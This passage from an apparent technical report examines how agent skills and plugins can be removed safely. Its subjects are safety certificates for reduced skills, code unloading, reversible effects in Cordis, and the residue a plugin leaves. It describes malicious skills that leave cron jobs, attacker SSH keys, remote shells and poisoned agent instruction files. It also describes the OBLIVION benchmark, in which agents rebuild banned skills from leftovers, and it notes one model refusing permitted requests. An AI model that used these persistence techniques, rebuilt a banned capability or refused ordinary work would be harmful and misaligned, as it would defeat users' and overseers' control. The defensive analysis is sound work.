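4. Approve the reduction only if the agent completes nearly as many permitted requests as before and no forbidden action takes effect.

With *S* for the full skill and *S′* for the reduced one, the two conditions are

U(*S′*) ≥ U(*S*) − 10 percentage points, and E(*S′*) = 0,

where U is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes and E is the number of forbidden actions that take effect. Both conditions must hold for every model that will use the skill, and a good score on one cannot make up for failure on the other.

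The study covered twelve skills for devices such as door locks, heaters and microphones, mostly in simulation. An automatic procedure deleted each clause whose removal did not hurt performance on permitted requests. It removed 94.5 to 97.9 per cent of the clauses, depending on the model. In 31 of 48 cases it deleted every clause, which amounted to removing the skill while keeping the tool. The table shows how many of 108 forbidden requests per model led to the forbidden action.

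| Model | Full skill | Reduced skill | Reduced skill, with the safety conditions restored as text | Reduced skill, with a separate check before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

In total, forbidden actions took effect 265 times in 432 attempts with the reduced skills, compared with 38 times with the full ones. Every reduced skill had passed its tests on permitted requests, so those tests did not detect the problem. Gemma's results also show that a written rule may be a weak safeguard even while it is still in place.

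The separate check stopped every forbidden action in the tests because it does not rely on the model's cooperation. With the check in place, GPT-5.6-sol still failed the certificate, completing 27 of 36 permitted requests instead of 34. It had declined to attempt most of the other nine, and the check had not rejected any permitted action. When Zhan and colleagues combined the check with a short statement of the model's responsibilities, all four models passed, although one more refusal would have made GPT-5.6-sol fail.

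The obvious precaution before removing a skill is to find its safety conditions and move them into the runtime. Suppose the SKILL.md of invoice-totals includes an instruction to post a total only after the user confirms it. If the customer removes the skill but keeps its tool server connected, the agent can still call `post_total` but has no instruction to ask first.

A certificate covers only the requests and effects in its tests. People must also identify which clauses are safety conditions. The study's only physical test used one camera. Even so, a certificate is a much better basis for a removal than a benchmark of permitted tasks, which never tests whether the agent can refuse.

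The certificate covers only whether a removal is safe, not whether it happened. If a runtime reported deleting a skill but left it fully in place, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6 would still pass, because with the full skill they completed as many permitted tasks as before and carried out no forbidden ones.

### Why runtimes struggle to drop code

Ji's models of the three runtimes record which tools an agent can call, but not whether a removed tool's code is still in memory. This matters for a native plugin because code that stays in the runtime's process may still run. Unloading code safely has been a problem in conventional programming systems for decades. Other parts of a program may hold references to the plugin's functions or data, and if the system frees that memory while it is still in use, the program can crash or behave unpredictably. Most systems therefore wait until the code is unused,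 and some never remove it.

Java loads each class, its basic unit of code, through an object called a class loader. Oracle's *Chapter 12. Execution*, part of the Java language specification, allows a system to unload a class only when the garbage collector, which frees memory the program can no longer reach, could reclaim the class's loader. Otherwise the program might need the class again, and reloading it could lose stored values and repeat the side effects of its start-up code. Even when unloading is allowed, Java does not require it, since the specification treats it as a way to save memory. A plugin system can give every plugin its own loader, but one forgotten object in a cache may keep the whole plugin in memory.

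In Microsoft's .NET platform, the command for unloading a group of code files only starts the process. According to Microsoft's *How to use and debug assembly unloadability in .NET*, unloading finishes once no thread is running the plugin's code and nothing outside the group refers to it. The guide includes a program that fails to unload for four reasons: the host keeps two references to the plugin's entry point, the plugin holds on to one of its own objects, and the plugin starts a thread that sleeps forever. These are ordinary mistakes, but a malicious plugin could make them on purpose. The older .NET Framework could force unloading by aborting the plugin's threads. Current .NET relies on cooperation, but a host can detect when unloading is complete by keeping a weak reference, which does not hold the plugin in memory and becomes empty once the plugin is gone.

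Programs in C and similar languages load native libraries with `dlopen` and release them with `dlclose`. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems describes a call to `dlclose` as a "statement of intent" and lets the system keep the code in memory (POSIX Programmer's Manual, *dlclose(3p)*), so a success code does not mean that the library has been removed. One reason it may remain, given in the Linux manual and quoted in a bug report to GNU (2019), is that another library may depend on the same code, which the system can remove only when everything using it has released it.

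The Linux kernel is stricter with its own modules, such as device drivers. It counts the users of each module and normally won't remove one that is in use. It also won't ordinarily unload a module that lacks a function to clean up before removal. An administrator can force the removal on kernels built to allow it, but the kernel then marks itself as tainted because it may no longer be reliable.

Erlang, a language for telephone exchanges and other systems that must not stop, can replace code while a program runs. Erlang's *Compilation and Code Loading* explains that a module can have two versions in memory, current and old, and that processes already running the old version may continue in it. If someone loads a third version, the system removes the old one and terminates any process still using it. This avoids a restart, but faulty code can keep running after a security fix is installed.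 Removing it immediately requires explicitly purging the old version, which terminates any process still using it.

### Restarting the host

Many plugin systems avoid these difficulties by restarting the process that contains the plugins. Visual Studio Code runs its extensions together in a process called the extension host and cannot unload the code of just one. Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, found in June 2026 that 87 of the 100 most-installed extensions contain executable code. Once such an extension has started, disabling or uninstalling it requires restarting the host, which interrupts all the other extensions. The editor can remove the remaining 13 without a restart because they contain only things like colour themes and keyboard shortcuts.

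The figure of 87 counts extensions that contain code, not removals that Shi and colleagues tried. A restart is needed because of how the extension host works. Extensions can provide a `deactivate` function, but according to Shi and colleagues it only lets an extension shut down cleanly when the host process ends, and does not remove it from a running host.

Restarting discards caches, open connections and half-finished work, which can take seconds or minutes to rebuild. This matters little to someone who removes an extension twice a year, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that keeps replacing its own components while it works, which is the case that most concerns Shi and colleagues. Their framework, Cordis, tries to avoid restarts by recording how to undo each change a component makes.

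Restarting is still the most dependable way for a runtime to ensure that a native plugin's code is out of its memory. When a process ends, the operating system reclaims its memory, whatever references or threads the plugin left behind. JavaScript has no standard operation for unloading an imported module, so a runtime such as OpenClaw, which imports plugins into its own process, has little alternative to restarting. A local tool server is much easier to unload because it has its own process, which the runtime can stop without disturbing anything else. This is a good reason to run even trustworthy plugins in separate processes.

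Ending one process does not stop other programs that the plugin started. If the runtime saves conversations and reopens them after the restart, the text of SKILL.md may also return to the model's context.

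## Reversing a plugin's effects

Shi and colleagues designed Cordis to remove plugins without a restart. Plugins make changes through the runtime, and each change comes with an inverse, a function in the plugin's code that undoes it. The runtime stores these inverses and runs them when someone removes the plugin.

### Revertible effects

Let γ stand for the state of everything the runtime manages, such as its tool registry, hooks and settings. An effect *e* is revertible if performing it in state γ gives a new state δ together with an inverse *g* that leads back:

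*e*(γ) = (δ, *g*), where *g*(δ) = γ

An effect's inverse has to work only in the state that the effect produced. If a plugin raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 120, the inverse sets it back to 30. On a machine where the timeout was 45, the inverse would have to set it to 45, so the plugin can supply the inverse only when it makes the change.

Suppose a plugin changes the runtime's state from γ₀ to γ₁ and then to γ₂, and the inverses of these changes are *g*₁ and *g*₂. Running *g*₂ restores γ₁, and then running *g*₁ restores γ₀. The same holds for any number of changes, as long as the runtime undoes them from latest to earliest. In another order, an inverse may run on a state it was not made for.

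Suppose the invoice firm also offers invoice-totals as a native plugin, which makes four changes as it loads:

| Step | Change | Stored inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the runtime's network timeout from 30 to 120 seconds | Set the timeout to 30 |
| 2 | Open a connection to the accounting service | Close that connection |
| 3 | Add a hook that checks the amount before each `post_total` call | Remove that hook |
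| 4 | Register the tool `post_total`, which uses the connection | Delete that registry entry |

The runtime removes the plugin by working from the bottom of the table to the top. It deletes the tool, removes the hook, closes the connection and restores the timeout. If it worked from the top down, it would close the connection while the agent could still call `post_total`. Because this plugin adds the hook before the tool when it loads, the agent can never call the tool without the check. If the plugin registered the tool first, the agent could briefly call it unchecked during both loading and removal.

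Cordis starts the inverses of a plugin's separate effects concurrently, so a slow inverse may still be running when the next begins. Where the order matters for safety, a runtime should wait for each inverse to finish before starting the next.

Cordis also uses the stored inverses when loading fails. If the accounting service refuses the connection at step 2, Cordis runs the inverse of step 1 and marks the plugin as failed, so no half-loaded plugin remains.

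### The recovery theorem

Other plugins may change the runtime's state while invoice-totals is active, so returning to the state from before it loaded would erase their work. The main theorem of Shi and colleagues therefore sets a different target. Suppose invoice-totals starts loading in state γ, other plugins then make the changes *h*₁ to *h*ₘ, and *G* is the combined inverse that the runtime has stored for invoice-totals. If the current state is γ′, then

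*G*(γ′) ≃ *h*ₘ(…*h*₁(γ)…)

The right-hand side is the state that the other plugins' changes would have produced if invoice-totals had never loaded. This assumes that invoice-totals did not load other plugins that made changes. The symbol ≃ means that plugins cannot distinguish the two states using any operation available to them, although the states may differ in other ways, such as memory layout.

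The result depends on four conditions:

- Every change goes through the runtime.
- Each inverse undoes the change it came with.
- When two plugins operate on the same shared value, their operations are independent: the order makes no difference to the final state, and neither operation affects the result or the inverse that the other returns.
- Each plugin declares which other plugins' services it uses, and the runtime removes the users of a service before its provider.

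A further theorem covers the whole history of a running system. Under some extra conditions, such as no circular dependencies and no plugins that failed to load, the runtime settles into the same state it would reach if started fresh with only the remaining plugins. A developer could test this by loading and removing a plugin, starting a second copy of the runtime without it, and comparing the two registries.

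### Changes that bypass the runtime

A native plugin can write a file or set a global variable without going through Cordis, which leaves the runtime with no inverse operation to undo the change. This problem arises more often with skills, because when the model follows a SKILL.md and runs a shell command, the runtime has the command's text but usually no record of what the command changed.

Shi and colleagues count a location as inside the system only if the runtime has exclusive power to modify it and can restore its earlier state. A scratch file in a private folder qualifies, but a file that other programs use does not. One tool call can affect locations both inside and outside the system. The runtime can close the connection to the accounting service, but the totals that the plugin sent over it are already outside the system.

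A plugin can bypass Cordis's tracking by mistake. If it uses another plugin's link to the runtime, perhaps obtained through a shared variable, Cordis records its changes under the other plugin and leaves them in place when it removes the plugin that made them. A malicious native plugin can also bypass the tracking deliberately, because it can reach the runtime's underlying objects directly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted code needs a sandbox that the programming language cannot provide.

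### Inverses that are wrong or fail

Cordis does not check that an inverse works. In the published pseudocode, a step can return no inverse and loading continues. Shi and colleagues describe complete recovery as "an invariant of the system rather than a matter of developer discipline". That is true of the theory, which admits only plugins with correct inverses, but too strong for the software. Cordis does make mistakes less likely, because the author writes each inverse next to the change it undoes and does not have to write the combined inverse.

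A plausible inverse can be wrong in unusual states. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools by how reversible their effects are. Their draft ratings listed a Git commit as fully reversible because Git's soft reset command undoes it. When they tested this in a repository with an unfinished merge, the reset did not restore all of the earlier state. Tests on ordinary commits alone would not have revealed the problem.

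An inverse can also raise an error or never return. The theory covers errors during loading but treats an inverse as a function that always succeeds. If closing the connection fails, the runtime should still try to restore the timeout, then report the removal as incomplete and name the step that failed. It should be careful about rerunning all the inverses, because the user may have since set the timeout to 90, and a second run would change it back to 30. Cordis avoids this by running each inverse at most once.

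Formal checks are possible for simple data structures. Shi and colleagues cite Kim and Rinard, who verified inverses for the operations of several kinds of sets and maps. A tool registry is a similar structure, so the runtime's developers could verify the inverses of its operations a single time and use them for all plugins.

The runtime's developers could also write the inverses themselves. Nooks, a system for the Linux kernel, records the kernel resources that an extension acquires and uses its own clean-up code to release them if the extension fails. This limits extensions to resources that Nooks already has code to release, whereas a Cordis plugin can introduce new kinds of effect. For plugins from strangers, the limit seems worth accepting, because a malicious author could not supply a false inverse.

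### Two plugins that change one value

Even correct inverses can restore a wrong value when plugins are removed in a different order than they were installed. Suppose exchange-rates also changes the network timeout, and each plugin's inverse restores the value from before that plugin's change. The last column shows the timeout most recently set by a plugin that is still installed, or the original timeout if no installed plugin has set one.

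| Event | Actual timeout | Correct timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Before either plugin loads | 30 | 30 |
| invoice-totals sets 120 and saves 30 | 120 | 120 |
| exchange-rates sets 60 and saves 120 | 60 | 60 |
| The user removes invoice-totals | 30 | 60 |
| The user removes exchange-rates | 120 | 30 |

The first removal takes away a setting that exchange-rates still needs. The second restores a value set by a plugin the user has already removed. Both inverses meet the definition of a revertible effect, but the two changes are not independent, because the timeout depends on which plugin set it last.

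The runtime can avoid the conflict by keeping separate entries for the user and each plugin and applying the largest value. The entries would be 30 for the user, 120 for invoice-totals and 60 for exchange-rates. Each inverse deletes only its own plugin's entry, so removing invoice-totals leaves a timeout of 60, and removing exchange-rates as well leaves 30. If the user changes the setting, the runtime updates the user's entry, and no later removal overwrites it.

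To satisfy the theorem, the runtime must also keep plugins from reading the combined value. Otherwise exchange-rates could read 120, choose a slower server as a result, and keep using that server after invoice-totals was removed. Random identifiers are better than numbered ones for the same reason. On Unix-like systems, a program that opens a file must get the lowest free number, so the number a plugin gets depends on which files other plugins have open.

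Separate entries work for tools and for hooks that only observe events or reject calls, but they don't make all hooks independent. For example, if one hook deletes account numbers from outgoing requests and another logs the requests, their order determines whether the log contains account numbers. The theorem does not cover such chains unless a single plugin manages the whole chain and sets the order.

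Saved copies of files have the same weakness as saved settings. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. When someone else had changed the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, kept later changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit. Where the changes overlapped, it left the conflict for someone to resolve, which is the right behaviour when a runtime cannot tell which version the user wants.

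### Plugins that depend on the removed one

Suppose another plugin, monthly-report, reads last month's figures through the connection that invoice-totals provides. Its author has declared this dependency, so Cordis removes invoice-totals as follows:

1. It marks invoice-totals as unloading, so that no other plugin can start relying on the connection.
2. It runs the inverses of monthly-report while the connection is still open, in case the plugin needs it to finish cleanly.
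3. When monthly-report is inactive, it runs the inverses of invoice-totals.
4. It keeps monthly-report installed and starts it again if another plugin offers the same service.

Shi and colleagues prove that this process finishes if the dependencies contain no cycle, the number of plugins is finite, and every plugin loads in a limited number of steps. Two plugins that need each other never start, and the runtime can use their declarations to report the problem.

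The proof assumes that every inverse returns. In the published pseudocode, Cordis sets no time limit on the wait in step 3, so a dependent plugin that hangs during its own clean-up can block the removal of its provider. A malicious plugin could declare a dependency on another plugin to block its removal. A runtime should therefore set a deadline, after which it ends the process that contains the stuck plugin.

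Undeclared dependencies are harder to handle. One form of access in Cordis refuses services a plugin has not declared, but it cannot detect a dependency that exists only in prose. If another skill's instructions tell the model to call `post_total`, the runtime will still remove the tool without warning, and the problem will show up only when the call fails.

People can come to depend on a plugin's changes too. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a database table, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table left the database as it was before the agent acted but also destroyed the new row. A runtime that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect removal.

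### The Koishi case study

The practical evidence for Cordis comes from Koishi, an open-source chatbot framework built on it. Over four years, people have contributed more than 4,000 plugins, including database drivers and connections to messaging services. An operator can disable a plugin from a web console, and Cordis reverses its effects while the others keep running. The console is a separate Cordis application that runs in the browser.

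Koishi shows that independent authors, including inexperienced ones, can write plugins this way without a separate uninstall routine, but not how often their inverses are right. Shi and colleagues did not measure what removed plugins left behind, how much the tracking slows a program, or how Cordis compares with another design. They acknowledge that the evidence comes from one community and one programming language, and they leave tests on agents that rewrite their own components for future work. Koishi also uses version 3 of Cordis, whereas the paper presents version 4, which handles effects differently.

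A forgotten timer in a chatbot could go unnoticed for months, so the number of plugins is weak evidence of complete removal. The study also does not test a plugin designed to resist removal, which is the most important case for security.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

The examples so far mostly concern the runtime's own state, where exact inverses are often possible. For actions that change something outside that state, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three classes. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

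| Effect | Class | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file write that the runtime still holds in memory | Reversible | Discard the write | Nothing |
| A charge to a customer's card | Compensable | Refund it | Two entries on the statement, and perhaps a fee |
| An email that the customer has read | Irreversible | None | The customer's knowledge of what it said |

For buffered file writes, Metere has the runtime hold each change in memory and save it to disk only after the operation has succeeded and the runtime has logged it. If something goes wrong before then, the runtime discards the change. This protects against errors during a task but helps little with a plugin that the user removes a month later, because its writes are already on disk.

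According to Waghmare and Sufi, a saved write can be undone exactly only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the change can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A runtime that keeps an old copy of every file can still fail the last condition.

The three papers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Metere classes it as irreversible because the runtime cannot restore the earlier situation by itself. Waghmare and Sufi also put delivery to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction can repair some harms but not others, so the stricter label is better for security decisions. If the firm emails a customer the wrong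 total, a correction may fix most of the damage, but if it emails one customer's invoices to another, no later message restores confidentiality.

Exact reversal may be rare among the tools that agents use. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated, 333 were in the lowest class, which is mainly for read-only calls. In the draft ratings, 31 of the other 203 were labelled exactly reversible and 115 were in the most severe class. The figure of 31 may be too high, because only two tools received that label when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings suggested by an AI system. The ratings are too uncertain to give a firm proportion.

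A better tool can make these effects more reversible, although, as Zhai and colleagues point out, a better model cannot. The accounting service could return an identifier for each posted total and offer a call that uses it to cancel the posting. The runtime would have to store the identifier when it posts the total. Few systems seem to prepare for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

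### Transactions and sagas

Database transactions have long offered a stronger form of undo. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until it commits, the database can cancel it and can normally hide its changes from other users. Cancelling is enough to reverse the changes because nobody else has acted on them. But a plugin may run for months, and a database cannot hide the plugin's changes or lock the affected records for that long.

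Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long-running work. A saga consists of smaller transactions that commit one at a time, each with a compensating action. If one fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed transactions in reverse order. Because other users can see the intermediate results, the state after compensation may be acceptable without matching the original.

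Developers have adapted this method to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. A compensating action written by a language model can be wrong in the same ways as any other inverse, so a cancellation function provided by the service is preferable.

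The recovery theorem does not automatically extend to compensation. Compensating actions can run in the same last-to-first order as inverses, but Shi and colleagues point out that extending the theorem would require a new proof that different plugins' actions are independent when the result only has to be acceptable. For example, a refund and a loyalty discount based on total spending may give different results depending on which comes first.

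The runtime can avoid some compensation by withholding an effect until it is unlikely to need undoing. For example, it might hold the March total until the user approves it. The delay is harmless for a monthly total but would make a chat plugin useless.

A saga compensates because the work has failed, but a customer who removes invoice-totals may still need the totals it posted. The runtime should therefore undo the plugin's registrations and settings by default, and ask before compensating for completed work. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, proposes a suitable dialog. Before a rollback, the dialog shows which steps the system would restore and marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically.

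### Destroying the plugin's process or sandbox

The alternative to storing inverses is to run the plugin in a separate process, container or WebAssembly instance and destroy that on removal. This needs no cooperation from the author, so it works even if the plugin's clean-up code is missing, broken or malicious. How much disappears depends on what the runtime destroys:

- Ending a process closes the plugin's files and connections but, like a restart, can leave programs it started running.
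- Destroying a container also ends the programs inside it and can delete its private files, though not files in folders it shares with the host.
- Dropping a WebAssembly instance lets the host reclaim its memory. Anything it did through the host's functions may remain.

Separation turns ordinary function calls into calls across a boundary, which take longer and can fail partway. If the runtime destroys the process during a `post_total` call, it may be unable to determine whether the accounting service recorded the total. Plugins also can't share objects in memory as freely, and each sandbox takes time to start and uses additional memory. For most agent plugins this overhead should matter little, because the model's responses take much longer.

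Destroying a plugin's container and applying stored inverses leave different effects unreversed. This table assumes that invoice-totals runs in a container and changes the runtime through a narrow set of calls.

| Effect of invoice-totals | After running the inverses only | After destroying the container only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and hook entries in the runtime | Gone | Still there |
| Higher network timeout | Restored | Still 120 seconds |
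| Connection to the accounting service | Closed | Closed |
| A background program it started without telling the runtime | Still running | Gone |
| A report it saved directly to a shared folder | Still there | Still there |
| Totals in the accounts | Still there | Still there |

The two methods work best together. The container confines the code, and the runtime stores an inverse for each change the plugin asks it to make outside the container. Cordis supports this through a bridge, a trusted component in the runtime that makes those changes on the plugin's behalf. On removal, the runtime should first stop accepting calls from the plugin, then run the bridge's inverses and destroy the container. Otherwise, the plugin could register its tool again after the inverses had run.

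## What remains after a plugin is removed

Running a plugin's inverse operations and destroying its container undoes only the changes that went through the runtime or stayed inside the container. A plugin can also act through external services and through the model, which may save a note or edit a file on the plugin's instructions. Residue is anything a plugin caused that still exists or still acts after its removal. Some residue is worth keeping, such as the report that survived a tool's removal in Ji's OpenHands test, but other residue can keep doing harm or bring the plugin back.

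The places to look for what a removed plugin leaves behind fall into six groups. One is the vector index, which stores text as lists of numbers so that a search can find passages with a similar meaning.

| Where the residue is | How it can act later | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and scheduled jobs | The operating system runs a script that the plugin saved | List scheduled jobs, start-up programs and running processes |
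| Settings and hooks | A hook runs at its next event, or a loosened rule stays loose | Compare the configuration with a copy from before the installation |
| Agent memory and vector indexes | A search returns an old note and the model follows it | Search for the plugin's name, tools and web addresses, and read the notes from sessions that used it |
| Context and transcripts | The model still has the skill's text, or the user reopens an old conversation | Inspect the context and search the saved transcripts |
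| Credentials and remote accounts | Anyone with a copy of a token keeps using it | Check the list of sessions and tokens at each service |
| Other plugins' state | Another plugin uses altered instructions or copied data | Check the other plugins against their pins and search their data directories |

A text search misses notes the model has paraphrased. Comparing the machine with a copy from before the installation is more thorough, but it also turns up everything the user and other programs have changed since.

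### Scheduled jobs and instruction files

Deleting a skill does not cancel a job it has scheduled with the operating system. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes auto-updater skills from the first wave of attacks on ClawHub, in early 2026. These skills installed malware and registered a cron job, a command that a Unix-like system runs on a schedule, so the attacker's control channel outlasted the skill. ClawHub later removed the skills from that wave or marked them as malicious, but a marketplace cannot cancel a job on a user's machine.

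VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes several other methods. A skill called evilweather displayed the London weather and, in the same command, added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for administrator logins. The key gives the attacker access only if the machine accepts remote logins. Another skill, better-polymarket, started a remote shell in the background that could keep running after the agent exited.

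A plugin can also leave behind lines it added to an agent's standing instruction files, a kind of residue that ordinary programs lack. The installer for a skill called devinism, which presents itself as a harmless "AI religion", writes reminders into AGENTS.md and into SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. These lines may remain after the user deletes the skill's folder. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls this memory file poisoning. The technique needs no running process, so a conventional malware scanner has little to detect. A skill called wake-up uses the agent's own scheduler instead. It installs HEARTBEAT.md and tells the agent to process it every four hours, which gives the publisher a regular chance to send new instructions.

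These findings come from reading malicious skills, so they establish that the methods exist but not how often they leave residue on real machines. The defence takes little effort in any case. VirusTotal recommends making the instruction files read-only by default, monitoring them and reviewing each change like a code change. A runtime that already computes digests for plugins could also compute them for these files. It should also record which plugins were active at each change, because months later the user may not remember where a given line came from.

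### What uninstall commands delete

According to OpenClaw's documentation, its uninstall command prints a preview and then removes the plugin's settings, its entries in the index and in the allow and deny lists, and usually its folder. If the plugin was supplying the agent's memory system, OpenClaw switches back to the default one. It leaves a marker that the plugin is disabled, because a repair at the next start-up might otherwise reinstall it. The documented list covers OpenClaw's own records and files but does not mention cron jobs, lines in AGENTS.md or tokens at other services, so users cannot rely on the preview to show everything a plugin leaves behind.

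According to Anthropic, Claude Code's uninstall command deletes a plugin's data directory by default once the user has removed the plugin everywhere. The plugin's ordinary settings are in the user's settings file and its secrets in the operating system's credential store, so someone checking for leftover data has to look in both.

OX Security's *You Can't Just "Delete" OpenClaw* describes how the company's researchers tried to remove the entire runtime. They deleted secret keys in the web interface and found them still on the disk. Uninstalling OpenClaw through npm, as users on Reddit suggest, removed the program but left a folder of keys and settings. It also removed the official clean-up command, which is part of the program. For users who have already uninstalled OpenClaw this way, OX Security gives commands that delete two folders named after an earlier version but, apparently by mistake,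 not `~/.openclaw`, the folder it says npm leaves behind. The tests date from OpenClaw's first weeks of popularity, and current versions may behave differently.

### Text in the context and transcripts

Claude Code detects when a user deletes a skill's files during a session, but the deletion affects only what the agent can load next. According to Anthropic's skills documentation, an activated skill's text enters the conversation as a message, and Claude Code does not read the file again. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and adds back the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, so a deleted skill's instructions could survive the summary too. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation after removing a skill.

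Transcripts can last longer. Anthropic warns that Claude Code saves them as plain text, and that they can contain tool definitions and any password that a command printed. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to auto memory, the notes that the agent keeps about a project. The `claude purge` command deletes a project's transcripts and notes, including everything in them that is unrelated to the plugin. A transcript has no effect until somebody reopens it or an agent searches it for a way to do a task.

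### Credentials and remote accounts

Deleting a token from a laptop does not cancel it at the service that issued it. If invoice-totals had sent a copy of its access token to the invoice firm, the firm could keep posting totals until the customer revoked the token at the accounting service. OX Security advises former OpenClaw users to log out, end sessions and replace keys on every platform they had connected. Revoking access is much easier if each plugin has its own token, since the user can cancel one without breaking the others.

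*Scraping Sticky Leftovers*, by Santhanam, Dang and colleagues, studied 678 popular Android apps that had their own sign-up process. Remote accounts are hard to inspect from outside, so the study used each app's traffic with its server to infer whether an account still existed after the app was uninstalled or the account was deleted. Account information remained after uninstallation for 254 apps. People often want this, because someone who removes a video app from a phone may still watch in a browser. The 17 apps that kept information after the user deleted the account are harder to excuse. The study also found that 437 apps offered no way to delete an account. Removing a plugin can likewise leave account information at any service where the plugin opened an account.

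### The Android precedent

Researchers have studied residue on phones far more systematically than residue in agents. In *Life after App Uninstallation*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2016) examined 122 services in Android 5.0.1 that store data for apps. Over six person-months, they read the source code by hand to find data that remained after an app was removed, devised an attack for each case and tried it on a device. They found 12 kinds of residue, 11 of them exploitable, and sorted the 12 kinds into credentials, capabilities, settings, history and permissions.

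In one attack, an email app called myMail had saved users' passwords in a system service. The researchers installed a second app that declared the same account type. While myMail was present, Android did not let the second app read the passwords. When they uninstalled myMail, Android made the second app the owner of the account type, and it could read every password.

In another attack, an app left a reference on the clipboard that used the same identifier as Yahoo Mail's message store. After the app was removed, the reference pointed to nothing. The researchers then installed Yahoo Mail, and a companion app used the old reference to read Yahoo Mail's messages.

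The team tried eight attacks on ten devices. Some devices lacked the features involved, leaving 65 valid attempts, of which 54 succeeded. Fixes in newer versions of Android accounted for 10 of the 11 failures. Google acknowledged all the findings.

The underlying mistake was to protect leftover data with an identifier, such as a package name or user number, that was unique at any one moment but could later pass to another app. Agent runtimes could easily repeat it. If a runtime finds a plugin's saved data by name alone, a stranger's plugin called invoice-totals could get the old one's settings and token, much as strangers could have taken over npm packages through abandoned repository names.

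Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a list of identifiers used by removed apps and asking the user when a new app claims one of them. This stopped every attack in the study, but only because the list covered every identifier involved. Under this approach, removing a plugin safely requires deliberately keeping a small record of it.

### Rebuilding a removed skill from its leftovers

An agent can sometimes rebuild a removed plugin from residue without an attacker compromising anything. Suppose the customer's IT department bans invoice-totals as unsafe, but an old transcript still contains the definition of `post_total` and a cached file contains most of `sum.py`. If a user asks for the April total, the agent could read both, write a new script and register a new tool that does the same job, and none of these steps would look dangerous by itself.

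Shan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, presented a benchmark for this problem and a defence with two parts. The first part cleans six places: the skill registry, vector memory, the file system, transcripts, stored tool schemas and a placeholder for rules about the agent's behaviour. Each place has an adapter, which works as follows:

1. It finds material about the banned skill.
2. It prepares to delete the material or put a marker in its place, in a way it can still reverse.
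3. It commits the change.
4. It writes a receipt to a log.

If preparation fails in one place, a coordinator reverses the preparations in the others. If a commit fails after others have succeeded, the log remains, so an operator can see which places are clean. Each receipt contains the adapter's report of what it did and the results of probes for leftover material. The six places do not include credentials or remote accounts.

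Cleaning can miss things, so the second part monitors what the agent does afterwards. It labels whatever the agent reads from leftover material about the skill, and anything the agent derives from that material. The agent may still read and summarise. The guard checks labelled material when the agent is about to run it as code, use it in an outside action, or write it somewhere that could make the skill permanent or usable, such as a saved file, long-term memory or the tool registry. The guard then either blocks the step or makes an "audit-only" decision, which logs the step and lets it proceed.

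The main test had 160 cases: 88 attacks, 8 harmless cases that resembled attacks and 64 ordinary tasks. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 88) | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed (of 64) | Cases blocked | Audit-only cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 1.000 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier version of the guard | 66 | 0.750 | 63 | 13 | 9 |
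| OBLIVION | 10 | 0.114 | 64 | 13 | 73 |

OBLIVION cut the attack success rate from 100 to 11.4 per cent while the agent still completed every ordinary task. Other defences did worse at either stopping attacks or preserving ordinary tasks. Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped every attack but failed all 64 ordinary tasks. ClawGuard, which checks tool calls and registry changes, allowed every ordinary task but let through 45.5 per cent of the attacks.

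### How far to trust the OBLIVION result

The audit-only decisions make the headline figure hard to interpret. OBLIVION blocked 13 cases, yet 78 attacks failed. In a second test with 30 attacks, it blocked none and made 24 audit-only decisions, and 24 attacks failed. Most likely, the scoring counts an audited attack as a failed one, although the cleaning may have stopped some of these attacks. Shan and colleagues say that audit-only decisions are not evidence of enforcement in a real product. If only blocks had counted, about 75 of the 88 attacks in the first test would have succeeded, a rate of 0.85.

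A runtime could instead refuse every audited step, but that would probably stop a lot of legitimate work. The 64 ordinary tasks were fairly easy to tell apart from attacks. On 128 harmless tasks that looked more like attempts to restore a skill, agents completed 84.4 per cent with no defence, 74.2 per cent with OBLIVION and only 18.8 per cent with a stricter combination of cleaning and blocking.

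The benchmark also used skills and leftovers made for the test, and it simulated the registry changes, outside actions and code execution. For the harder tasks, a DeepSeek model wrote the responses and fixed programs scored them. The success rate of 1.0 without a defence means that the attack cases worked as designed, but it does not estimate how often an agent would rebuild a banned skill in everyday use. The main comparison has no version that only cleans, so the value of the cleaning is unknown.

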